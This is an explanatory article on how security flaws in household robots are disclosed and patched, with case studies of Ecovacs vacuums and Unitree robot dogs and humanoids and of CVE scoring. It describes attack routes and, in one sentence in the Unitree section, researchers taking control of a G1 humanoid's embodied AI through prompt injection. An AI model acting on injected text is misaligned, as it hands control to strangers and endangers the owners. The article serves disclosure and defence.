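# Vulnerability disclosure and patch obligations for AI-enabled household robots

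## How a flaw in a home robot is found, reported and fixed

A household robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves around a home or garden to do a job for a private owner. Most models now on sale contain a networked computer. Its software, like nearly all complex software, has vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can use to make the robot do things its owner has not allowed. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the manufacturer, and eventually the public, about these flaws. Patch obligations are legal or customary duties to supply a fix.

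The household robots covered here are robot vacuums, lawn mowers, window cleaners, companion robots, and the robot dogs and humanoids that private buyers can order. They fit the definition in *Robot hazards* (2018) of personal service robots as those that lay people use for a non-commercial task. Concern about such robots predates most of these products. In 2009 a University of Washington team tested three toy and home-surveillance robots, two of them with a camera, a microphone and a web connection, and described ways such robots might hurt their owners or damage the home.

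### The parts that matter for security

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested a Hookii Neomow robot mower with an AI agent built for security work. The mower had a camera, a laser scanner, satellite positioning, a Linux computer, Wi-Fi, and a cellular modem that reaches the internet even without the owner's Wi-Fi. It held 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property and sent its position to the manufacturer every 30 seconds.

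Firmware is the software stored on the robot. Humanoids are built on much the same software as the mower. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) describes humanoids that use Linux, a layer of robot middleware that passes messages between programs, and an over-the-air channel through which the manufacturer replaces the firmware.

A new robot needs the household's Wi-Fi password, which the owner's phone usually sends over Bluetooth during set-up. After that, commands may go from the phone app straight to the robot or through the cloud, meaning the servers that relay commands, store data and distribute updates. The robot's manufacturer may not run these servers itself. The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested, connects by Bluetooth to a phone, which connects to a platform run by another firm, Gizwits. Different products may also share an app.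 *Beware of the App!* (2019) counted only 32 companion apps for 96 popular smart devices, so one insecure app can expose many products.

Unlike a webcam, a robot has motors. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50-kilogram robot dog moving at three metres a second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of a 15-kilogram weight after falling a metre and a half. A legged robot also has to balance continuously, so even a short interruption of its control signal can make it fall.

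### Three routes of attack

Physical access is the narrowest route, because a burglar, repairer or previous owner who opens the casing can work on the electronics of only that one machine. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities mostly omits such attacks, unless the product has a specific defence against them that fails. Physical access matters more for learning about a robot model, because anyone can buy a unit and study it at leisure.

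An attacker within radio range can compromise a robot without touching it, usually over Bluetooth. In 2024, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that they could turn on the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs home robots this way. The range depends on the hardware. For the window cleaner, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite the radio module's datasheet, which gives a range of up to about 70 metres. That could cover a pavement and several neighbouring flats. They found that the robot accepted commands from any device in range, and they warn that an attacker could cut the suction while it clings to a window. An attack can also spread beyond the attacker's own radio range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a wormable flaw in robot dogs and humanoids, meaning that an attack could spread from one compromised machine to the next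 without a person's help.

The cloud route works at any distance. A flaw in the manufacturer's servers can expose many robots at once, as a permission error did with DJI's Romo vacuum. On the Hookii mower, the researchers found login details that every mower in the fleet shared. Together with a weakly protected server, these gave access to 267 connected machines. The routes can therefore overlap, since what a finder learns from one robot on a workbench can work on the whole fleet.

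### From private report to publication

Suppose someone discovers that a robot vacuum accepts commands from any nearby phone. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they report the flaw privately to the manufacturer, the manufacturer develops a fix, and the details are published on an agreed date or after a deadline. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual timings as an acknowledgement within 24 to 48 hours and a fix within 30 to 90 days, depending on severity.

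The first obstacle is often finding someone to report the flaw to. Of 491 manufacturers of connected consumer products in that survey, 199 (40.53%) gave security researchers a way to contact them, and only 136 of those gave some idea of how long a response would take. The survey has no separate category for robots. Its sample comes from retailers' best-sellers, so little-known robot brands may well do worse.

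Once a report arrives, the manufacturer's security team triages it by trying to reproduce the flaw, looking for the cause and deciding how urgent it is. Many reports go no further. PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of an older edition of the handling standard, lists the possible reasons: the team cannot reproduce the bug, already knows about it, sees no security effect, traces it to another company's component, or finds that the product is obsolete. The last two are especially relevant to robots, which contain many bought-in parts and can keep running long after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. If the report passes triage, engineers write and test a fix, and the company releases it and publishes an advisory telling owners what was wrong and which version fixes it.

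Two international standards describe this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a company's dealings with outsiders. Its American edition, ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019), requires only that a public policy give a preferred contact method. It recommends stating the policy's scope and what communication a reporter can expect, and it leaves a disclosure timeline optional. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019) requires a manufacturer to have an internal policy for investigating and fixing flaws. That policy should name the responsible departments, guard against leaks and set a target schedule for fixes. A company can follow both standards without promising owners a date for a fix. A working draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability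 handling and disclosure processes*, will replace the 2019 edition.

Some manufacturers also pay for reports through bug bounties. A bug bounty lists the products it covers and the payment for a valid finding, which is usually higher for more severe flaws. Only 44 of the 491 companies surveyed by Panesar and colleagues ran one.

If the manufacturer promises no date, the finder can set one. The usual deadline is 90 days, which Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero popularised, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Until recently, a company that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of that allowance on 13 November 2026, arguing that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure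 Policy*, the details now come out on day 90 whether or not a fix exists. The limit drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, and it is already seven days for a flaw that attackers are using. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the AI company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, dates the change to 2027.

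### CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE record is a public catalogue entry that gives one vulnerability a number, a description and a list of affected versions, so that owners, shops and regulators can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities, which include manufacturers, security firms, bounty companies and national response teams, may issue the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to issue a number to the authority whose remit fits best, often the manufacturer. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the body must direct someone else to issue the number. MITRE, an American non-profit, is one issuer of last resort.

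Several of the rules affect robots. Issuers may not refuse to number a flaw merely because it is in a cloud service. They should also number flaws in products that no longer get fixes, with a tag that marks the product as unsupported, although an individual issuer can decline to do so. VicOne, a security company that issues numbers for robotics, excludes products at the end of their life in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A flaw must also be published to receive a number, so if a manufacturer quietly repairs its own server and nobody outside the company publishes the flaw, there may be no record of it.

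The severity score beside a record usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 adds two quantities, rounds the sum up to one decimal and caps it at 10. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component they are:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 at worst;
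- exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user interaction.

The severity formula assigns a reach value of 0.85 to an attack over the internet, 0.62 to one within Bluetooth range and 0.2 to one that needs physical contact. A flaw that gives complete control, is easy to use (0.77), and needs neither a login (0.85) nor any action by the owner (0.85) scores 9.8 over the internet, 8.8 over Bluetooth and 6.8 through physical contact. The formula does not account for injury or for how many robots share the flaw.

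Scores also depend on who assigns them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the window cleaner's open Bluetooth connection a 9.1, which CVSS version 3.1 allows only if the scorer treats the attack as coming over a wider network or as affecting another component. They also did not request CVE numbers for any of the 38 vulnerabilities they found in three products, arguing that the CVE system mainly gives researchers a credential and does little to get flaws fixed. Anyone who counts robot flaws from the CVE catalogue will therefore count too few.

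### Server fixes and firmware fixes

When the flaw is in the cloud service, the manufacturer can fix it on its own servers and protect every robot within minutes of the change going live. Owners do not need to do anything, and a robot that was switched off at the time uses the corrected server when it next connects.

A firmware fix has to be installed on each robot separately. The robot must be online, so a mower stored in a shed for the winter cannot receive it. The manufacturer must still support the model, and someone must accept the update unless the robot installs it automatically. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap", and disclosure deadlines do not include it. Under Project Zero's present terms, if a company releases firmware on day 89, owners have one day to install it before the details are public.

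Some flaws must be fixed both on the server and in the robot's firmware. If every mower stores the same login details, changing them only on the server will cut off each mower that still has the old firmware, but leaving them unchanged means anyone who has obtained them can still use them. The update process may also be unsafe. The window cleaner, for example, accepted new firmware without checking for the manufacturer's digital signature.

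### Publish, coordinate or keep quiet

Those who favour full publication, which means releasing the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix, argue that it helps owners protect themselves. An owner who knows that a robot's Bluetooth is open can switch the machine off immediately. Publication also puts pressure on the manufacturer to fix the flaw. Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers let companies set the publication date for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months while some never came. Once it set deadlines, 95.5% of the flaws it reported were fixed in time, by its July 2025 count. This is good evidence for deadlines, but it gives much weaker support for publishing on the first day.

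Attackers can also read the published details of a flaw. Project Zero argues that one published bug is rarely enough for an attack, since an attacker must usually combine several and make the result reliable. This is plausible for a modern phone or browser, but it applies poorly to the robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, which had faults as basic as a missing password check. AI has also reduced the effort needed to turn a published flaw into a working attack.

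Keeping a flaw secret can also protect owners when a firmware fix will take months to reach most machines, or will never come, because it avoids helping attackers who have not already found the flaw. This worked for a long time because few people understood robot software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has removed that barrier. Given only a product name and supervised by people, their AI agent helped find the 38 flaws in about seven hours. Secrecy also denies owners the information they need to decide whether to keep using the robot. Even so, six manufacturers in the survey by Panesar and colleagues have policies that forbid disclosure.

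Coordinated disclosure is meant to give the manufacturer time to fix a flaw without letting it block publication. It looks like the best default for most home robots, but it needs people with time to handle the reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a mailing list for open-source security, Stanley (2026) wrote that private handling was "bursting at the seams" because of the volume of new reports. Greg (2026) replied that dropping the private period would not produce fixes any sooner and would only add interruptions.

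Coordinated disclosure works only if the manufacturer cooperates. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote to Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, the company answered that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Someone who reports a flaw and gets that reply can stay silent, take the flaw to a government or industry body, or publish it without the company's cooperation.

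## Ecovacs: a Bluetooth flaw reported in 2023 and left open

In December 2023, Dennis Giese reported a Bluetooth flaw to Ecovacs, a leading maker of robot vacuums based in Suzhou, China. The flaw let a nearby attacker break into the company's vacuums and mowers. Unlike Hypershell, Ecovacs did not turn away the report it received, but it did not fix the flaw either. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* reports that the flaw was still open in 2024, when journalists at Australia's ABC News used it, with the owner's permission, to take over a vacuum and look through its camera.

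Giese and Braelynn Luedtke (credited as "braelynn") gave the first public talk, *Sucking dust and cutting grass*, within weeks of the private report. At 37C3, a hacker congress held in Germany in late December 2023, they presented research on Ecovacs robots that had begun in 2018. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists nine flaws that the pair found and gives 27 December 2023 as the publication date for eight of them. The ninth and most serious, which lets an attacker in Bluetooth range run commands on the robot, became public on 11 August 2024, after the pair spoke at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

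If the December report covered that ninth flaw, as Bitdefender's account implies, Ecovacs had more than seven months to fix it before the details came out. For the other eight it may have had less than four weeks, well short of the customary 90 days.

### What an intruder could reach

CISA warns that an attacker within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could in some cases combine several flaws to take complete control of a robot. Some of the flaws gave access to the camera and microphones. An attacker with complete control could also read whatever the robot stores, including its map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

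Estimates of the Bluetooth range differ. *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024) gives 450 feet, about 137 metres. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* gives 50 metres for the vacuums and more than 100 for the mowers, which have stronger radios, so Paganini's figure probably describes the mowers. Kaspersky adds that some models keep Bluetooth on all the time and that every robot used the same encryption key for the connection. A hijacked robot could in theory attack others nearby, making the flaw wormable.

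Ecovacs robots with cameras play a recorded message to tell people the camera is on. An intruder who already controls the robot can delete or change that recording, and Paganini notes that no light comes on either. Users must also enter a four-digit PIN to watch the live video. The phone app checked the PIN but the server and the robot did not, so a skilled attacker who had logged in to the account could skip it.

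CISA's advisory scores each flaw and gives the date of any fix the agency knew about in January 2025:

| Weakness | Severity | Public since | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runs an attacker's commands over Bluetooth | 9.6 | 11 August 2024 | 19 November 2024 (eight vacuums), 30 November 2024 (four mowers) |
| Predictable administrator password | 7.6 | 27 December 2023 | None listed |
| Robot accepts forged firmware | 7.5 | 27 December 2023 | None listed |
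| Robot does not verify the server it contacts | 7.4 | 27 December 2023 | 17 December 2024 (20 models) |
| App does not verify the server it contacts | 7.4 | 27 December 2023 | 17 December 2024 |
| Attacker can skip the video PIN | 6.5 | 27 December 2023 | 17 December 2024 |
| Robots share one Bluetooth key | 6.3 | 27 December 2023 | None listed |
| Mower's anti-theft PIN stored unprotected | 3.3 | 27 December 2023 | None listed |
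| Intruder can remove the camera warning | 2.3 | 27 December 2023 | None listed |

These scores rate each flaw separately. The camera warning flaw scores lowest because an intruder must already have deep access to the robot to tamper with the warning, but that warning may be a family's only sign that someone is watching.

### "Physical access" and a fourth-floor office

After the DEF CON talk, Ecovacs told the news site TechCrunch that the flaws were extremely rare in ordinary use and "require specialized hacking tools and physical access to the device". It said users did "not need to worry excessively about this". *Ecovacs says it will fix bugs that can be abused* (2024) reports that the company would not commit to fixing the flaws but changed its mind two weeks later.

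The company's description fits the predictable administrator password, which CISA scores as a physical attack, but not the Bluetooth flaw, which only requires the attacker to be within radio range.

ABC News showed this in a report that OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) dates to 3 October 2024. Sean Kelly of Brisbane let the reporter Julian Fell attack his own vacuum, which Kelly had owned for most of a year. Giese prepared the attack software. Notebookcheck reports that Fell took over the robot from a park while it was in a fourth-floor office. According to *Latest Tech News* (2024), the vacuum gave no sign that someone else was controlling it.

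The demonstration proves that the attack worked from outside a building, but it involved one robot and an expert's help, so it does not show how often criminals had tried it. ChannelNews' *ABC Ecovacs Rant Failed To Tell The Full Story* sided with the company, objecting that ABC News had found no local attack by anyone except a professional hacker. That is a reasonable point about how likely such an attack was in 2024, but Fell, a journalist, needed only to be nearby with software that somebody else had written. Once such software exists, people can use it without the skill needed to write it.

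Ecovacs responded that customers could go on using its robots with confidence, and promised a firmware update for the X2 series in November.

### Which robots got fixes, and when

The update arrived on 19 November 2024, 100 days after the flaw became public and about eleven months after Giese's report. Ecovacs' *Bluetooth Remote Code Execution (BLE RCE) Vulnerability in Deebot Product Series* (2024) lists patched firmware for eight vacuums: the X2 OMNI, X2 COMBO, X2S, X5 PRO, X5 PRO PLUS, X5 PRO ULTRA, T30 OMNI and T30S. In the notice, Ecovacs thanks Giese, Luedtke and a third researcher, Chris Anderson. Fixes for four GOAT mowers followed on 30 November, according to CISA. CISA listed the fix status of three other models, the AIRBOT Z1, N30 OMNI and N30 PRO OMNI, as "Unknown".

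Ecovacs published two more notices on 17 December. *Missing TLS Certificate Validation in App Initial* (Ecovacs, 2024) covers the failure to verify servers and lists patched firmware for 20 models, including the older X1 and T10 ranges. Six of those models appear in the November notice with the same version numbers, so their November update had already fixed this second flaw a month before Ecovacs told owners about it. *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (Ecovacs, 2024) announces a PIN fix in both the app and the server, 356 days after the PIN flaw became public.

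Ecovacs says in these notices that it has "proactively pushed" the firmware, but also that users complete the fix by running the system update. The December notice limits the push to "active users", which excludes robots in storage.

CISA's January advisory still listed no fix for five of the nine flaws. One of them, the predictable administrator password, had been public for nearly 23 months when Ecovacs' *Serial Port and Password Security Vulnerabilities in Deebot X2 OMNI Devices* (2025) announced a fix for a single model.

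### The takeovers of May 2024

Hackers had already taken over Ecovacs vacuums in American homes when Ecovacs told users not to worry. *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, from Tom's Guide, reports that at least three Deebot X2s were hijacked within a week in May 2024, in Minnesota, California and Texas. These attacks came three months before the DEF CON talk that Kaspersky suggests inspired them.

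Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) retells what the Minnesota owner, lawyer Daniel Swenson, told ABC News. Swenson heard something like a broken-up voice coming from his vacuum, opened the app and saw that someone outside the household was using the live camera and remote control. He changed the password and restarted the robot. Almost at once it began to move again, and a voice shouted racist obscenities at him and his family. Global News reported that a robot chased a dog around a Los Angeles home and that, five days later, another shouted racial slurs at its owner in El Paso.

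Ecovacs blamed reused passwords. According to Digital Trends, the company told ABC News that it had detected a credential stuffing attack, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords stolen from one website on another. Ecovacs said that all the logins came from one internet address in an "unusual" location, and that it had promptly emailed customers telling them to change their passwords.

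Malwarebytes disputes that this is a full explanation, because the intruder should have needed a PIN as well as the correct password to open the video or steer the robot. Giese and Luedtke had shown in December 2023 how to bypass the PIN, and one of them said Ecovacs' first attempted fix was insufficient.

The two accounts are compatible. According to CISA, an attacker must already be logged in to exploit the PIN flaw, and a reused password would supply the login. Bluetooth is a much less likely route because the attacker or an accomplice would have had to stand near homes in three distant states within a week. PC Gamer also doubts that Bluetooth was used. The second intrusion Swenson experienced is harder to explain. The server may not have ended the intruder's session when Swenson changed the password, but none of these reports establishes that.

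The evidence that strangers controlled these robots is good. Swenson watched it happen in the app, owners in different cities described similar attacks in the same week, and Ecovacs acknowledged an attack on customers' accounts. The evidence for reused passwords is fair, though it comes from a company with an interest in blaming its customers' habits. We can strongly infer that the intruders used the known PIN flaw, because a password alone should not have given them the access they had. But CISA's assessment of the flaw, dated 15 January 2025, records a public demonstration and no active exploitation. The strength of this evidence now matters legally because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for connected products, ties a reporting duty to reliable evidence of malicious use.

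The number of victims is unknown. These intruders made themselves obvious, and anyone who only watched would have given owners nothing to report.

### Where the report stalled

Kaspersky writes that Giese and Luedtke received no response from Ecovacs. Mozilla Foundation's *Ecovacs Deebot*, an undated product review that appears to predate these events, found that Ecovacs had no programme for researchers to report bugs. Ecovacs repaired some flaws, but the two researchers told Kaspersky that the company had little success and ignored the most serious ones.

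Ecovacs then failed at triage. An engineer who reproduced the Bluetooth attack would have seen that it needed no physical access, yet in August 2024 the company was still telling reporters that it did. Ecovacs also communicated poorly with owners. Swenson asked whether the same thing had happened to other people but says he never heard about the PIN problem.

The researchers can also be criticized for publishing early. The PIN flaw had been public for about five months when the takeovers began, and the talk may have helped the intruders, although there is no evidence that it did. Ordinary owners do not follow hacker congresses, so without a notice from the manufacturer, publication informed attackers more than customers. But Ecovacs took almost a year to fix the flaw properly even with the details public, so it seems unlikely that a longer private period would have produced a faster fix.

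Publicity is the most likely explanation for why Ecovacs finally acted. The company did not fix the Bluetooth flaw in more than seven months of private notice, but it promised a fix after two weeks of press coverage and released the firmware 47 days after the ABC News report. That report doesn't fully explain the release, because Ecovacs had already promised fixes in August and firmware for a dozen models takes time to build and test. CISA is unlikely to have prompted the November update unless it was privately involved earlier than its documents show, since its first dated assessment is from 21 November, two days after the company's notice.

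Ecovacs much better handled the same researchers' next report, which found that the vacuums' base stations accepted firmware without checking it. Ecovacs first published *Base station communication security issues of DEEBOT series products* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, the first version of CISA's advisory, republished by the German security-response team CERT@VDE, listed fixes for two models and Ecovacs' promise to fix the rest by 31 May. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* confirmed fixes for every listed model on 10 July, and CISA knew of no attacks. heise online's *Ecovacs Deebot* notes that owners had been able to install the updates for some time before the detailed CVE records came out.

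Ecovacs now also publishes notices about other people's findings, such as *WiFi Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Deebot Product Series* (2025), which credits the researcher Eyüp Sabri Kayacan. However, some of the underlying mistakes have come back. In December 2025, Ecovacs disclosed in *Product Server-Side Security Update Notification* (2025) that its servers did not properly check permissions before giving access to camera media. A month later, the company announced in *Product Server-Side Security Update Notification* (2026) that it had fixed a flaw in the X8 PRO OMNI that let attackers run commands on the robot through its Wi-Fi settings. Giese and his colleagues had found the same general weakness in the Bluetooth connection.

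## Unitree: two Bluetooth disclosures a year apart

Like Ecovacs, Unitree Robotics handled a later Bluetooth report much better than an earlier one. The company started in Hangzhou, China, in 2016 and makes robot dogs and low-cost humanoids. In 2025, three researchers told it that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control of four of its models. Unitree said a fix could take years, then stopped replying. When another researcher reported a similar attack in 2026, Unitree fixed its servers before the details became public, and it paid him a bounty.

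Andreas Makris, one of the 2025 group, had already dealt with Unitree over a backdoor (a hidden way in) he found in the older Go1 robot dog. In a reply of 1 April, reported in Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said that newer models, such as the Go2 dog and the humanoids, had a "more secure upgraded version" and did not share the problem. Six weeks later, Makris and his colleagues wrote to Unitree about flaws in those newer models.

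### UniPwn

Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov called their attack UniPwn. It used the robots' Bluetooth set-up connection and combined three weaknesses. All the affected robots shared one secret key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot had the key for all of them. The login check was so weak that anyone with the key could pass it. The robots also did not check the input they received during set-up, which let an attacker run commands with full administrator rights.

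The affected models were the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to NVD (2025), a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, all Unitree models run firmware descended from the same code, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. Because of this shared code, one mistake reached both dogs and humanoids.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a Texas hacker group that issues CVE numbers, dates the researchers' first contact with Unitree to 14 May 2025. They struggled to find the right person. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025) says they tried LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses, and that Unitree created an address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion. The two sides discussed a possible bug bounty, but Unitree showed little interest in the flaws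 themselves. On 20 July it said a fix might take years.

Part of that estimate is understandable because replacing the key meant updating every robot, as with the Hookii mowers' shared login details. But the unchecked input was a separate and much simpler mistake, and it is hard to see why fixing it would take years. Unitree could have corrected it in an ordinary firmware update without replacing the key, and strangers could then no longer have used the set-up process to run commands.

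The researchers published on 20 September, 129 days after first contact and well past the customary 90 days. Their conduct is open to some criticism, because IEEE Spectrum reports that Makris had already posted the shared keys on X in July, when Unitree had given owners neither a fix nor a warning.

Nine days after publication, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send out updates soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix the flaw. It's unclear whether Unitree has since fixed UniPwn on all four models. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes a demonstration from May 2026 in which Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree dog through the same kind of unchecked Wi-Fi input. Jordan's dog may have had old firmware, so the demonstration doesn't prove that current versions are still vulnerable.

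AHA! gave its part of UniPwn a CVSS score of 7.3 out of 10, which probably understates the danger. The score is for an attacker who has logged in and cannot interrupt the robot's operation. But AHA! calls the login requirement "somewhat misleading" because a stranger could easily get past it, and the researchers' published demonstration rebooted the robot. The score would be 8.8 for an attacker who needs no login and gains complete control of the robot over Bluetooth.

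### The Go2 reports in between

Unitree's handling had begun to change before the 2026 case. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, reported flaws in the Go2. They found the first two days after the robot arrived and wrote to Unitree on 29 October 2025, less than six weeks after UniPwn became public. Unitree replied the next day and asked them to try newer firmware. Their original attack failed on it, but they found another the same day.

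Unitree's security team had reproduced both attacks by 18 November. On 19 November the company opened its Security Response Center, a public channel for reports. Laflamme praises the team for answering promptly but describes it as "stretched extremely thin".

Still, the confidential report leaked. Laflamme had put it at a web address that only Unitree was supposed to have, but on 6 November a researcher at a Chinese security lab shared it on X, apparently without realising that it was private. The researcher took the post down when asked. Laflamme considers the post an honest mistake but points out that the lab should never have had the link. His timeline does not connect the leak to the Chinese rules that require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to the government.

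The pair first tried to reserve CVE numbers through one issuer on 5 January 2026. They eventually got two from the security firm VulnCheck on 20 February, within hours of asking it.

Unitree released firmware V1.1.13 on 24 February, three days before Laflamme published. Unitree probably won't fix the first of the two flaws on the EDU edition of the Go2, which it sells for research and teaching. Laflamme attributes this to the "nature and requirements of that offering". Researchers buy the EDU edition to program it, and some of the access they need would count as a flaw in a household robot. But an attacker could still get near a university's robot, and its owner has paid for a machine with a known weakness.

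In December 2025, three other researchers, Qu, Xu and Xiao, presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at a German hacker congress. It described a cloud-side flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained complete control of the robot through prompt injection, by giving its embodied AI (the AI system that senses and acts through its body) text that it wrongly treated as instructions.

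In February 2026 the NVD added a record of a weakness in how Unitree protects firmware updates (NVD, 2026). An attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update, and the robot would still trust it. The record covers every model Unitree was selling at the time. According to the record, nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the flaw is less urgent than UniPwn. It's still serious, because owners depend on the update process to receive every other fix.

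### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, the research edition of Unitree's smaller humanoid, and reported two flaws in May 2026. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2. One lets an attacker on the robot's local network take complete control, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, scores it 8.7. The other, which Laflamme named UniBLEed, can be exploited from Bluetooth range without pairing or a password. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* scores it 7.7, lower than the network flaw partly because the attack is more complex.

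The Bluetooth attack had to be more complex because the robot no longer seems to have relied on a key shared across the whole range. An attacker needed the key for the specific G1 they were targeting. Anyone with a Unitree account could recover that key through Unitree's cloud service, which did not check whether they owned the robot. Weak authentication on the robot and unchecked input during Wi-Fi set-up then gave the attacker control.

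Unitree added the missing ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, according to Laflamme's timeline, quoted in Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). The fix was on the server, so it covered every G1 at once but didn't repair the firmware. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that an attacker could still use the Bluetooth route with an account linked to the target robot, or with a key obtained earlier.

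Laflamme published on 27 August. The next day, The Hacker News could not find a fixed firmware version in any Unitree guidance and asked the company for one. VulnCheck's advisory doesn't name one either. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics, 4 December 2026) says, citing Laflamme, that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version reportedly blocks the attack.

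Nobody outside Unitree has publicly confirmed that version 1.5.5.0 fixes the flaw. Laflamme has a working attack and is well placed to test the update, but has not done so. Owners should install it anyway, because the firmware it replaces has a published flaw, but a laboratory with several G1s would be sensible to keep them on a separate network until someone tests the update.

The reported bounty also varies. Laflamme's timeline, as Paganini quotes it, records $5,000 paid on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth flaw and $1,000 for the other. Modern Robotics reports that he earned $6,700 for the work. The $5,000 figure is better documented because it has a date and a breakdown. A later payment of $1,700 would make both figures correct, but neither account mentions one.

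### Why researchers called both attacks wormable

A robot has the same Bluetooth equipment as the laptop or phone an attacker would use, so once an attacker controls one robot, its computer can search for others in range and repeat the attack on them. With UniPwn, each robot already stored everything needed for the attack, because they all shared the same key. AHA! points out that an attacker could also walk a captured robot towards new targets, which an ordinary computer worm cannot do.

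How far such an attack would spread depends on how many robots are near each other. Suppose a hijacked robot comes within range of n others, a fraction v of them have the flaw, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. It then infects n × v × p robots on average. If that number stays below one, the outbreak dies out. It could easily exceed one in a university lab with ten robots, eight of them unpatched. A single humanoid in a suburban house would probably infect no others unless a neighbour had one too.

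Laflamme's test with two G1s in one room showed that the attack can pass from one robot to another. It provides little evidence of how the attack would spread through walls or across a building where some robots are switched off or run different firmware.

The 2026 attack was also easier for Unitree to stop. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) says the attack could pass from each G1 to the next "and so on indefinitely", but it could spread only while Unitree's cloud helped recover each new robot's key. According to The Hacker News, Laflamme accepts that the ownership check breaks the attack he demonstrated. Unitree had no comparable server to fix in 2025, so stopping a UniPwn worm would have meant updating the robots one at a time.

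There is no public evidence that anyone has released a worm for these robots. Radical Notion's *Unitree Vulnerabilities* counts 13 CVE records for Unitree since 2022, ten of them with public attack code and none in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Their absence from the catalogue is only mildly reassuring, because someone has to notice an attack before CISA can list the flaw. The harm could also be physical. Laflamme warns that an intruder could disable collision detection on a machine he puts at about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

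### The data a G1 sends to outside servers

The G1 sent out some of its data even when no one had broken into it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a study of a G1 for the security company Alias Robotics, was released a day before UniPwn became public. The study involved taking the robot apart, copying and analysing its files, examining its encryption, and watching its network traffic while it ran.

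The robot kept connections open to outside servers and sent them detailed information about its state, with no clear notice or request for consent. Alias Robotics' *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Security Analysis* places the servers in China and elsewhere. Two of the connections carried 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second and reopened automatically if they dropped. At those rates, a robot left on all day would send about 15 gigabytes. The Ammon News headline *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* doesn't necessarily conflict with this account, since a robot can keep a connection open and also send certain reports on a schedule.

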